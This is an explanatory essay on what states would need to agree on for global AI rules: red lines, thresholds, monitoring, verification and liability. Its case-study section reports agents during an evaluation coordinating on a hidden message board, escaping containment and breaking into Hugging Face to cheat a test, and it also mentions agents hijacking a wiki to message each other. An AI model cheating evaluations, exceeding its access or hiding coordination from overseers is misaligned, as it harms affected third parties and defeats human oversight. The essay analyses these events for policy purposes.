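# What states would have to agree on before global AI rules: unacceptable risk, monitoring and developer liability

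## The three questions behind global AI rules

Global AI rules are arrangements among several states to limit how artificial intelligence is used or how companies build and test it. A few exist, and many more have been proposed. They range from a common form for reporting accidents to a ban on whole classes of AI system. Negotiators keep returning to three questions that states have not settled: which risks are unacceptable, how outsiders can know what an AI company is doing, and who pays when an AI system does damage.

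### Models, developers and deployers

Most of the proposals concern frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability of their time. "General-purpose" means that the same model can draft a contract, write software and plan a laboratory experiment, so its maker cannot list in advance everything people will do with it. "Frontier" is harder to define because the highest level of capability keeps rising. Axios, in *Scoop* (2026), quoted a source who said that the White House's new framework for overseeing such models more or less relies on companies to recognise a frontier model when they are making one.

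The developer is the company or body that trains a model and decides on its release. A deployer uses someone else's model in a product or service, as a hospital does when it runs an appointment assistant on a rented model. The hospital knows its patients and sees the effects of the assistant's mistakes, but only the developer knows how the training went and what the tests showed. Laws therefore tend to divide duties between the two. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that the European Union's AI Act requires providers (roughly, the Act's word for developers) to build traces into AI-generated text and images that software can detect, and requires deployers to put labels where people will see them. A company that builds a product on its own model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, has both sets of duties.

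Harm from AI crosses borders easily. A developer in one country can sell online access to its model to a firm in a second, and that firm's product can then harm a customer in a third. A developer may also publish a model's weights, the large file of numbers that training produces. Anyone can then download the file and run the model, and nobody can recall the copies.

AI agents add another route. An agent is software that uses a model and other tools to carry out a task with little human direction, and with internet access it can act on a computer anywhere. In the spring of 2026, agents belonging to OpenAI took over a dormant German wiki and used it to pass messages among themselves, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. In September, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health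 statistics, as the Center on International Cooperation describes in *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). OpenAI's staff and records are mostly in the United States, where German and Australian inspectors have no right to enter and inspect.

### The forms an international rule can take

A treaty is an agreement that legally binds only the states that consent to it, usually by ratifying it at home. A framework convention is a treaty that sets out general duties and leaves the details to later agreements. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, proposes a framework convention to set limits on dangerous AI. The Council of Europe has already adopted one on AI and human rights.

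A political declaration creates no legal duty. Governments can agree on one quickly because abandoning it would bring them only some embarrassment. At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, 27 countries and the EU signed a ministerial statement on identifying levels of risk that frontier systems must not cross without effective safeguards. Technology companies made voluntary commitments at the same summit.

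Bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization publish technical standards, which specify, for instance, what records a company should keep or how a laboratory should run a test. Companies follow these standards by choice until a law or contract makes them compulsory. What a legal duty requires in practice can then depend on a standard that few politicians have read.

States can also pass similar laws at home without agreeing on a joint text. The EU went further and enacted a single statute for all its members. It covers foreign developers that offer their models on the European market, and sets fines of up to 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. States might combine these forms, using a treaty to forbid something, a standard to describe the test for it, and national law to provide the inspectors and fines.

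How a text gets adopted matters as much as its form. Many diplomatic bodies work by consensus, which the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea defines as "the absence of any formal objection". The chair asks whether any delegation objects, and if none does, the text is adopted without a vote. A government that dislikes the text can let it pass by keeping quiet, but a single objection is enough to stop it. India blocked the nuclear test ban treaty this way in 1996 at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva. The treaty's supporters then took the text to the UN General Assembly, which can decide by vote and adopted it by 158 to 3. But a vote cannot make a state ratify, and the treaty has never entered into force because some of the states whose ratification it requires have not ratified it.

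Writers on AI often use "consensus" more loosely. The OECD essay refers to a growing international consensus on red lines, and cites as evidence statements by scientists, a public consultation, a poll and the Singapore Consensus, a document about research priorities. These are evidence of opinion, but they don't show whether a delegation will object when the chair asks for objections.

### The questions and how they connect

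Stated in a sentence each, the questions are these:

- Which risks from AI should every state forbid, whatever the expected benefit?
- Who should watch AI systems and their developers, and how can one state check that another is keeping the rules?
- Who should pay when an AI system causes harm?

Suppose that states wanted to ban AI systems that break into other people's computers. They would have to treat the break-ins as an unacceptable risk, meaning one that a rule forbids anyone to take, either at all or without stated safeguards. They would then have to draw a red line, which is a stated limit on how AI may be used or how an AI system may behave. Since every capable model contains some knowledge of computer security, they would probably also want a threshold, which is a measurable level of training computing power or tested capability at which the ban or some lesser duty begins.

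The ban also needs a way to detect breaches. A developer can run an evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. Because a test covers a limited set of situations, most proposals add monitoring and a duty to report serious incidents. Monitoring is continuing observation by the developer, an outside assessor or a government. Serious incidents are events in which an AI system causes or nearly causes grave harm. When one government checks that another is keeping an agreement, the process is called verification.

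Breaking the ban must also have consequences, or companies will treat it as optional. These could include fines or liability, which is a legal duty to compensate for harm. There are two main kinds of liability. Negligence makes a party pay only if it failed to take reasonable care, while strict liability makes it pay for the harm it caused, however careful it was.

The dependence also runs the other way. A state will hesitate to accept a ban if it cannot check whether its rivals comply, so the available methods of detection limit what states can realistically forbid. A person who sues over an AI accident needs evidence, which is usually in the developer's logs, and those may not exist if no rule required anyone to keep them. Liability depends least on the other two, since courts can award damages for harm that no AI law mentions. But according to the OECD essay, compensation and penalties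 come after the event and cannot deter harm that ends in an irreversible loss of human control. Under the essay's proposal, a developer would have to prove in advance, for that class of risk, that its system will stay within the agreed limits. The argument is good for catastrophes but does little to settle how to treat ordinary accidents, where money can repair most of the damage.

### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

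An incident in the summer of 2026 raises all three questions. During a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI, AI agents escaped their closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. OpenAI had run the models without some of the safeguards in its customers' versions so that it could measure the full extent of their abilities. The model mainly responsible was an internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release.

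OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the trouble back to May, when agents that should have been working separately were leaving messages for one another during training. One internal team noticed some of this late that month. The managers who dealt with a related outage in early July did not grasp its significance, and testing resumed. Within days the agents had a new message board and a route to the internet, and by 11 July they were running commands on Hugging Face's servers to find material that would help them cheat on the test. No human directed the individual steps. Some agents came across the message board and declined to take part, describing the activity as unethical in their reasoning text. The break-in did not improve the scores. The agents acted on the assumption that the scoring would examine their method as well as their answers, but OpenAI's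 version of the test looked only at the answers.

According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face caught the intrusion, reported it to law enforcement and disclosed it publicly on 16 July, without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July. The company connected it to the Hugging Face breach the next day and announced the link on 21 July. So for several days Hugging Face was investigating the attack while OpenAI, which had developed the attacking system, did not know it had happened, as Fortune (2026) reported.

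The known loss to customers was small. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Hugging Face found the agents had accessed five customer datasets. Hugging Face found no effect on other customer-facing models or applications. The agents also compromised part of OpenAI's research infrastructure. OpenAI (2026) later updated its first public notice to add that the agents had used four accounts on four other services.

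Two outside organisations investigated: METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. Greenblatt (2026) summarises their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July, and about 700 joined the attack. The most common reason in their reasoning text was to learn how the scoring worked so they could trick it. The investigators took no payment from OpenAI and had access to staff and some 1,300 transcripts. But three people had six days on the premises, and the agreed scope excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, the full extent of the break-in and the quality of the planned repairs.

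The public therefore has to rely mostly on OpenAI's own account of its safeguards, which was fairly blunt. OpenAI conceded that its monitoring system had not been running on these evaluations. It estimated that its current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate deserves some caution, because OpenAI had improved its monitors with the hindsight of the investigation.

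The UN's scientific panel on AI and its critics disagree about what kind of failure this was. The panel, a body of 40 independent experts, devoted its first brief to the incident. In the press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), co-chair Yoshua Bengio named three conditions for loss of control, all present that summer: a goal at odds with what people intended, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson object in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (2026) that this account treats a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery and pushes ordinary liability aside.

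The two sides are closer than that title suggests, since the Panel also concluded that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked. But the cause still affects the case for common rules. Existing law may be able to deal with the problem if OpenAI was simply careless. The case for common rules is stronger if current training methods tend to produce such behaviour, because careful companies will then encounter it too. Anthropic, a rival developer, disclosed on 30 July that its own models had broken into three companies' systems during tests. The problem is therefore not limited to OpenAI, although both firms may have been careless in the same way.

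Governments reacted unevenly. An official said in Fox Business' *White House monitoring incident after OpenAI models escaped containment* that the White House's science adviser had been briefed and was monitoring the situation. Two days after the announcement, The National (2026) could not establish whether OpenAI had told the federal cybersecurity agencies. Fortune (2026) reported that Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, called for mandatory independent testing, incident disclosure and international cooperation. Axios found that by September the White House framework still had no process for public incident reporting, and Congress had passed no law defining an incident. California sued OpenAI in November.

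Officials in Brussels said that both companies had informed the European Commission before going public, and cited the incidents as proof that developers need to monitor their systems (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). The Commission's power to fine the makers of general-purpose models took effect on 2 August, less than two weeks after OpenAI's announcement. It is uncertain whether that power covers a case like this. The AI Act exempts research and testing before release, and MLex (2026) reported that lawyers and lawmakers could not say how the exemption applies once a model has escaped from its test. The UN Security Council discussed frontier AI in September.

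It is unclear what a ban would have forbidden here. It might have covered testing how well a model can attack software when its safeguards are lowered, but developers use such tests to find out which safeguards they need. It might instead have covered the agents' behaviour, in which case OpenAI would have crossed a red line without anyone at the company deciding to. It is also unclear whether states would call either one an unacceptable risk on the evidence of five datasets.

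It is also unclear who should have been watching. A check at release would have missed a model that its developer never meant to release. The Panel's summary of its brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, adds that no single country or organisation sees enough incidents to spot every emerging pattern, which suggests that somebody should be pooling reports. But that does not settle whom OpenAI was supposed to tell, how soon, or how Germany or Australia could have tested its account.

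On liability, there was no deployer to share the blame. The agents exploited passwords that users had left exposed and flaws in another supplier's software. Hugging Face's chief executive has said he sees no malicious intent. Should Hugging Face recover its costs only if it can show that OpenAI was careless, or simply because the agents were OpenAI's? If the owner of the German wiki wants compensation, which country's court should hear the claim?

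## What makes an AI risk unacceptable, and which risks states might agree on

Before governments could ban anything like the Hugging Face break-in, they would have to decide what kind of ban they wanted. Calling an AI risk unacceptable can mean that nobody should use AI for a certain purpose (a use ban), that no AI system should behave in a certain way (a behaviour ban), or that nobody should run the risk until certain safeguards are in place (a conditional ban). Most published lists of red lines mix the three.

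### Use bans, behaviour bans and conditional bans

The best-known use bans are in Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which now covers ten practices. Eight have been illegal since 2 February 2025:

- manipulating people with subliminal or deceptive techniques in ways that cause significant harm
- exploiting a person's age, disability or social or economic situation to the same effect
- social scoring, which means rating people on their conduct or character so that they suffer unjustified or unrelated disadvantages
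- predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits
- building facial-recognition databases by scraping faces indiscriminately from the internet or CCTV
- inferring emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons
- sorting people by their biometric data to infer such things as race, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation
- live biometric identification by police in public places, outside a few listed exceptions

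Police may still use live facial recognition to find a kidnapping victim or avert a terrorist attack, usually with prior approval from a judge or an independent authority. The Act also exempts military and national security uses. An "outright" ban therefore applies only to the practice as the law defines it, whatever its benefits, and much of the political argument is over that definition.

The EU's AI Act has banned two more practices since 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026): generating realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent, and generating child sexual abuse material. Both carry the Act's highest fines, according to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026).

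These additions restrict the sale of some systems as well as their use. Under the amendment's recitals, a provider may not sell a system intended for making such material. Nor may it sell a general image generator if the material is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards against it. Deployers break the law only if they use a system to make the material. The recitals also leave developers free to build the underlying technical ability. Article 5, which people usually describe as the part of the Act with no conditions, therefore now contains a conditional ban.

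A behaviour ban applies to what an AI system does, no matter who asks. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, an essay by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and other members of the Forum's council on AI, gives the example of an agent spying on someone through a webcam, which it must not do even to help with a user's legitimate request. Courts can enforce a use ban by punishing offenders afterwards, but they cannot fine an AI system, so a behaviour ban may have to take effect earlier, through requirements on how developers design their systems.

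Behaviour bans also differ in whether they cover acts or abilities. The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) contains both kinds. It came from a Beijing meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series that brings together Chinese and Western scientists. One of its rules is that no system should "take actions to unduly increase its power and influence", which bans acts. Another is that no system should "be able to" copy or improve itself without human approval and assistance, which bans abilities. A developer can satisfy a ban on acts by training a capable model not to perform them. A ban on abilities is much more demanding, because a model that can copy itself breaches it even if it never does so.

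The bans AI companies have accepted are mostly conditional. At the Seoul summit, companies promised to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". OpenAI's safety framework, for instance, commits it to stop developing a model with critical hacking abilities until the company has specified adequate safeguards.

Campaigners often put conditional bans in absolute language. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, an appeal launched around the UN General Assembly in September 2025, defines red lines as prohibitions on things "too dangerous to permit under any circumstances". Yet several of its examples are conditional, such as the bans on killing without meaningful human control and on self-replication without human authorisation. *Drawing the Line* (2026), by the human-rights organisation Global Partners Digital, sets a stricter test,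 reserving red lines for harms that are inherent in a system's purpose and that no safeguard can cure. Social scoring may well meet that test, but a general-purpose model with extensive knowledge of biology doesn't, because its purpose is harmless and the danger depends on who uses it and what safeguards are in place.

### Why two states can disagree about the same risk

Suppose that two states, A and B, must each decide whether to allow a new class of model for biological research. The figures here are invented. Each state compares its yearly gain with the expected harm, which is the probability of a disaster in a given year multiplied by the value the state puts on the damage. A allows the models and B wants a ban. B might have any of three reasons:

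| | Probability per year | Damage | Expected harm | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 1 in 1,000 | $1 trillion | $1 billion | $3 billion |
| State B, if it thinks disaster likelier | 1 in 100 | $1 trillion | $10 billion | $3 billion |
| State B, if it counts more damage | 1 in 1,000 | $5 trillion | $5 billion | $3 billion |
| State B, if it gains less | 1 in 1,000 | $1 trillion | $1 billion | $0.5 billion |

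If two states disagree because one thinks disaster is more likely, evidence can help. Joint tests, pooled incident reports and a scientific panel that both states trust might bring their estimates closer, although their estimates for an event that has never happened could still differ tenfold for years.

If B counts more damage than A, perhaps because B includes deaths all over the world and A includes only its own, the two governments could agree on every scientific fact and still want different rules. They would have to bargain, confine the ban to harms that both count, or adopt a liability rule under which A pays for damage abroad. Such a rule would add the missing $4 trillion to the damage A counts.

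If state B gains less than state A, perhaps because B has no AI industry, they disagree about how the benefits are distributed, and A could offer B access to the models or a share of the profits. If A's gain is mostly an advantage over a rival, A would give up much less under a ban that also binds the rival, provided A can check that the rival complies.

A conditional ban can sometimes let states agree on a rule despite this disagreement. Suppose safeguards cost $0.5 billion a year and cut the probability of disaster by 90%. On A's figures, the net benefit of allowing the models rises from $2 billion to $2.4 billion. If B thinks disaster is ten times as likely as A does, its expected net loss of $7 billion becomes a net gain of $1.5 billion. Both states should now want the models with safeguards, even though they still disagree about how dangerous the models are.

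Not everyone would accept this kind of calculation. Supporters of a ban on social scoring would say that a benefit to the majority can't justify degrading a few people. And if the harm is human extinction, any value assigned to it is hard to defend, and the result depends almost entirely on the value chosen.

### What the lists have in common

The Beijing statement lists five red lines, which its signatories called non-exhaustive. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, backed by more than 300 prominent figures and over 90 organisations, urges governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026. Its organisers give ten examples of possible red lines but endorse none in particular, leaving the choice to scientists and diplomats.

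The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* records a closed session of the Athens Roundtable in London in December 2025, where 76 experts from 16 countries came up with seven domains. The paper's specific red lines had notable support but not full consensus. The Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank, published *The Essential Convergence* in July 2026. According to the ICT4Peace Foundation's summary, it sets out four "extreme risks" for a global compact.

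China's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) classifies AI risks and pairs them with countermeasures, so the risks it lists are to be managed but not necessarily forbidden. TC260, a national standards committee, wrote it with research institutes and companies under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The previous version covered nearly thirty risks and was not binding, as Sheehan and Singer explain in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025).

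A dash in the table means that the list has no heading or example for the item. China's column is based on the preface to version 3.0 and accounts of the earlier versions, so a dash there means only that these sources do not single out the item.

| | Beijing statement, 2024 | Global Call, 2025 | Athens report, 2025 | Strategic Foresight Group, 2026 | China's framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons of mass destruction | Yes | Yes | Yes | Biological and chemical | Yes, and missiles |
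| Cyberattacks | Yes, if losses are serious | Yes, mainly on critical infrastructure | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Loss of control | Yes, as self-copying, self-improvement and power seeking | Yes, as self-copying and inability to shut down | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mass manipulation | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, among "cognitive risks" |
| AI in nuclear command | – | Yes | Yes | Under cyberattacks | – |
| Autonomous weapons | – | Yes | Yes | – | – |
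| Mass or political surveillance | – | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| Children's safety | – | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| AI control of power, water or finance | – | – | Yes | – | – |
| AI deciding criminal sentences | – | – | Yes | – | – |
| Open model weights | – | – | – | – | Yes |
| Loss of jobs | – | – | – | – | Yes |

All five lists include weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and all but the Beijing statement include manipulation. The Strategic Foresight Group's four risks nearly match the four that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats as systemic, according to *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025). Only the campaigners' lists include autonomous weapons, surveillance and children's safety.

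The overlap is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks, because the lists have shared origins. The Future Society helps to run the Global Call and also organised the Athens session. The Global Call cites the Beijing statement as a precedent. Its organisers report that the same six domains emerged "independently" at each of their workshops, but the campaign advocates red lines and convened the workshops to discuss them.

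China's framework is better evidence. Sheehan and Singer judge that version 2.0 was aimed mainly at Chinese ministries, standards bodies and developers, so its warnings about weapons and loss of control were probably not just diplomatic. Version 3.0 goes further on some points, warning in its preface that AI has begun to show a tendency to accelerate its own improvement and that people may fail to foresee or control where this leads. But it also makes promoting AI innovation the first priority, which limits how much we should expect China to give up to address these risks.

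### Testing the lists on hard cases

Every list of unacceptable AI risks includes help with biological weapons, and the Biological Weapons Convention has outlawed the weapons themselves since 1975. It is harder to define what counts as help. The World Economic Forum essay proposes that a good red line should be clear, obviously justified and the same everywhere, but concedes that this one is not clear. Whether advice is effective depends on what the user intends and already knows. A page on growing a virus is routine reading in a vaccine laboratory, but it could give someone trying to make a weapon the information they lacked.

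Drafters have drawn the line in different places. The scientists in Beijing would forbid a system to "substantially increase" anyone's ability to design such weapons. Participants in the Athens session discussed stopping systems from generating any formula or protein sequence that someone could use to make a biological or chemical agent. Taken literally, that would rule out much ordinary biology. China's version 2.0 recommended keeping sensitive data on these weapons out of training altogether. A conditional ban seems to fit best, since almost nobody wants to remove all biology from models.

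A binding ban on mass surveillance would be hard to agree on, even though many states have endorsed the idea. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* points out that UNESCO's 193 member states adopted a recommendation in 2021 that calls for a ban on social scoring and mass surveillance. But the recommendation is not binding, and each government can decide that it doesn't cover its own programmes. The EU's enforceable rule on police facial recognition is much narrower, restricting only real-time use in public places, with exceptions. More evidence about the risks would not help much, because some governments want the surveillance. Participants in the Athens session accepted that red lines based on human rights would have limited reach in a world with many non-democratic states.

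Military advantage is the main obstacle to agreement on autonomous weapons. In 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither gave up much, since handing that decision to a machine offers a state little and could destroy it. A drone that can pick its own targets after the enemy has jammed its radio link is much more useful, and a state that gives up such drones alone may put itself at a disadvantage. Compliance is also hard to inspect, because an inspector who sees a human approve each strike cannot easily tell whether that person is weighing the decision or just pressing the button. In early 2026, by the campaign's account, Anthropic refused to remove restrictions on fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance from a $200 million contract with the US Department of War. Since the US government would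 not accept these limits from a supplier, it seems unlikely to accept them in a treaty.

Loss of control is on every list too, but small differences in wording matter a great deal. For example, a diplomat could describe any of three quite different rules for the AI industry as a red line on self-improvement. Developers already use AI to help build the next AI, as the participants in the Athens session noted, so any cut-off will look arbitrary. Under the campaign's example, a system must not significantly improve itself "without explicit human authorization", so a company that authorised a whole programme of automated research in a single memo would arguably comply. The Beijing statement also requires human assistance, so the same company might be in breach if its staff merely watched. Some participants in the Athens session wanted to ban systems that update their own weights in real time,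 even with human approval.

A model could also cross the line unnoticed if it behaves well when it detects a test but otherwise pursues some other aim. China's version 2.0 recommended circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations, and the campaign's examples include a ban on developing systems that people can't shut down immediately if they lose control of them. Engineers can at least build and test such controls.

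Only China's framework treats open model weights as a risk in their own right. Sheehan and Singer call version 2.0 of the framework the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the subject. It warned that open models would make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones, and that faults in a popular model would spread to everything built on it. Its remedy was to strengthen the assessment of such faults, which Sheehan and Singer found unsatisfying.

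Conditional bans in general are hard to apply to open-weight models, because a developer can't maintain safeguards on copies it can't recall. The EU's recitals make some allowance for this. They treat a provider's release strategy as relevant to what corrective action is reasonable, and call for safeguards that withstand circumvention "without significant technical modification". Retraining an open model to remove its safeguards would presumably count as significant, so the safeguards wouldn't have to withstand it. That gap may be tolerable for fake nude pictures, but it would defeat the purpose of a ban on models that could help with a pathogen. A conditional ban on such models would in practice forbid publishing their weights. That rule would burden China more than the United States, because Chinese developers release many open models, with broad support from their government.

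### Amodei's proposal to start with biological weapons

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued for starting with narrow agreements that every country can support, such as a prohibition on using AI to develop biological weapons. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that he proposed this to a high-level meeting of the Security Council on 23 September, along with two other areas of cooperation: ways for states to assess frontier models and verify each other's commitments, and common global standards for testing, with a system for notifying others of serious incidents.

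Biological weapons are a sensible place to begin. In the invented calculation, the two states are close on all three counts, because no government openly claims a benefit from such weapons, an epidemic would not stop at a border, and the underlying prohibition is half a century old. Washington and Beijing, the two capitals that matter most, have also shown signs of interest. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026) reports that in May the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists and other rogue actors.

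A ban on *using* AI to develop biological weapons would add little by itself. The Biological Weapons Convention already prohibits its members from developing these weapons by any method, and terrorists would not be parties to a new treaty. The ban becomes useful when it requires developers to test models for dangerous biological abilities and to withhold or restrict any model that has them. It is then a conditional ban, so states would need to define dangerous help and agree on a way to check compliance. The Convention offers no example of how to check, since it has never had an inspectorate. Amodei paired the ban with evaluation and verification, and the proposal is much weaker if states adopt only the ban.

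The burden would not fall equally on developers either. Anthropic sells access to models that it runs itself, so it can maintain and update safeguards, while a company that publishes weights cannot. Clement Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, a business that depends on open models, told the same meeting that the biggest danger was the "asymmetry of powerful AI" between a few companies or countries and everyone else. Each man's advice suits his company, but that doesn't make it wrong.

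Some participants in the Athens session wanted to avoid a new agreement because they feared that negotiators would produce something weaker than the existing weapons treaties. They preferred to have international courts rule that those treaties already cover AI. That could avoid years of negotiation, but judges would then have to decide what information about viruses a model may provide.

### A short catastrophic list or a broader one

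Supporters of a short list of unacceptable risks argue that rival states could accept one. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy essay, which backs the Strategic Foresight Group's four risks, argues that states started with narrow, practical measures in civil aviation, nuclear safety and disease surveillance, then built on them. On this view, rivals can keep fighting over chips and markets while avoiding a few outcomes that would be catastrophic for all of them. The NUS Asia Research Institute's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* similarly argues that a shared perception of threat may be enough to get even strategic rivals to negotiate, and points out that states recently agreed on a UN convention against cybercrime.

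Global Partners Digital starts from harms that are already happening, including biometric mass surveillance, social scoring, predictive policing and systems built to manipulate people or exploit their vulnerabilities. It argues that banning these would not create new obligations, because human rights law already requires states to show that an interference with privacy or expression is lawful, necessary and proportionate. On this view, a red line just identifies uses of AI that can never meet that test. Limiting the list to catastrophes also raises a question of fairness, because it would cover what powerful governments fear might happen to them but omit harms that some of them are inflicting on their own citizens.

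The short list is also less neutral than its supporters suggest. Yoshua Bengio told the Security Council meeting that AI posed three major threats: catastrophic misuse, loss of control and concentration of power. Concentration of power is not among the Strategic Foresight Group's four risks, perhaps because the states and companies that would have to agree are the ones gaining power.

Europe's experience suggests that catastrophic risks may not be the easier ones to agree on. Early in 2026, users of Grok, the AI assistant on the social network X, generated thousands of nude images of real people, including minors. EU negotiators agreed on a ban in May, and it applied by December. No enforceable ban on a catastrophic risk has followed public outrage that quickly. The harm was visible, the victims were identifiable, and hardly anyone would argue that the images were beneficial. States outside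 Europe might well accept a similar ban, at least for child sexual abuse material, which many of them already criminalise.

But acting this quickly had drawbacks. EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by a network of digital-rights groups, argues that legislators added the new prohibitions "in a very rushed way" to a package that otherwise weakened the Act. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports that 81 members of the European Parliament had warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework to enforce the ban.

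States could list a few catastrophic risks in a treaty meant for everyone, and those that want broader rules could add a protocol on surveillance or policing. Rights groups have reason to dislike this, because the governments whose conduct worries them most would not join the protocol. But a broader treaty would not protect those governments' citizens either if the governments refused to sign it or weakened it before signing.

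### Whether the short lists agree on more than words

Critics can object that even the short list reflects agreement only on vocabulary. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy essay partly concedes this, accepting that the legal instruments are often incompatible and that a shared anxiety is not yet a policy. For example, "loss of control" mostly means to Western researchers that humanity can no longer direct or stop an AI system. Sheehan and Singer think that Chinese officials fear this too, but that for the Communist Party, AI escaping human control also means AI escaping the Party's control. A chatbot that keeps producing forbidden political content might therefore worry a Chinese regulator but would not worry an American one.

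Many participants in the Athens session feared that red lines would stay symbolic without a technical way to verify whether a system had crossed them. They were right, but a red line has to be defined before anyone can verify that a system has crossed it. A simple test of the definitions is whether the different lists would classify one real event the same way. The Hugging Face incident is a fair choice because all five lists include cyberattacks and the facts are fairly well known.

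The World Economic Forum essay would prohibit AI systems from breaking into computer systems, which OpenAI's agents plainly did. The Beijing statement covers systems able to carry out attacks causing "serious financial losses or equivalent harm", and access to five datasets hardly proves that the agents had that ability. Applying the example in the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* would mean deciding whether an escape from a test is an "uncontrolled release" and whether the agents could have disrupted critical infrastructure. A government could therefore endorse all three texts and still not know whether OpenAI had crossed a red line.

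## Turning a named risk into a measurable threshold

The signatories of the 2024 Seoul ministerial statement committed to agree on the thresholds at which a frontier model's risks would be severe without safeguards. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reports that they singled out models that could evade human oversight or act without human permission, and models that could help non-state groups develop chemical or biological weapons. Michelle Donelan, then Britain's digital secretary, said companies would set levels of risk beyond which they would not release a model, and countries would work out together where risks become severe.

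Several companies have since published such levels, but the governments do not seem to have agreed on any. In July 2026, more than two years later, the Geneva Centre for Security Policy essay reported only that national figures were moving closer together, and it presented a common figure as achievable. China did not sign the Seoul statement. The statement also gives negotiators little to build on, because its criteria for judging a model include capabilities, safeguards, foreseeable misuse and "other relevant risk factors". Two governments could apply these criteria in good faith to the same model and reach opposite conclusions.

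Vague wording matters more between rival states than in domestic law, where a court can settle what a word means. Suppose two states ban models that give "substantial" help with biological weapons, and a developer in one of them releases a model that the other considers a breach. The developer's government replies that the help isn't substantial. An inspection can't settle the dispute, because both sides agree on the facts. Each state also has a motive to read the word strictly for foreign companies and loosely for its own.

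A good threshold would have some connection to the danger, be hard for a developer to fake, and give both governments the same result when they measured it separately. Existing candidates meet some of these criteria at the expense of others. Computing power is easy to count but only loosely related to the danger, while tests of dangerous abilities are more closely related to it but much harder to agree on.

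### Counting computing power

A computing threshold applies a duty or a ban to any model whose training took more than a set number of FLOP, or arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer of a model above that figure can still argue that it is an exception, and the European Commission can designate a model below the figure if it makes the case for doing so.

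Most other figures are about ten times higher. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy essay lists several, including one from the Great American AI Act, a draft by members of Congress Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan.

| | Status | FLOP | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Law | 10²⁵ | Developer can rebut; Commission can add smaller models |
| South Korea's AI Framework Act and decree | Law | About 10²⁶ | Capability and effect on society |
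| China's TC260 framework | Not binding | Near 10²⁶ | Places advanced systems in a tier of their own |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft, June 2026 | Comparable to the two above | – |
| Strategic Foresight Group | Proposed international band, July 2026 | 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ | Abilities well beyond the previous state of the art |

Engineers can estimate a model's training compute before training starts. A common rule of thumb is to multiply the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in its training text, then by six. A model with 500 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens would take about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The EU would presume that this model poses systemic risk, but its compute would be below every other figure in the table.

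The great advantage of measuring computing power is that it depends on physical equipment. Suppose a chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, roughly what a good data-centre chip managed in practice in 2023. Reaching 10²⁶ FLOP would then take 29,000 of them running for 100 days. That requires a large building, a large electricity bill and a purchase order, each of which a foreign government might notice. The count also doesn't depend on the language of the training text or on opinions about what the model might do. Few measures would work better as a first filter for deciding which developers deserve a closer look.

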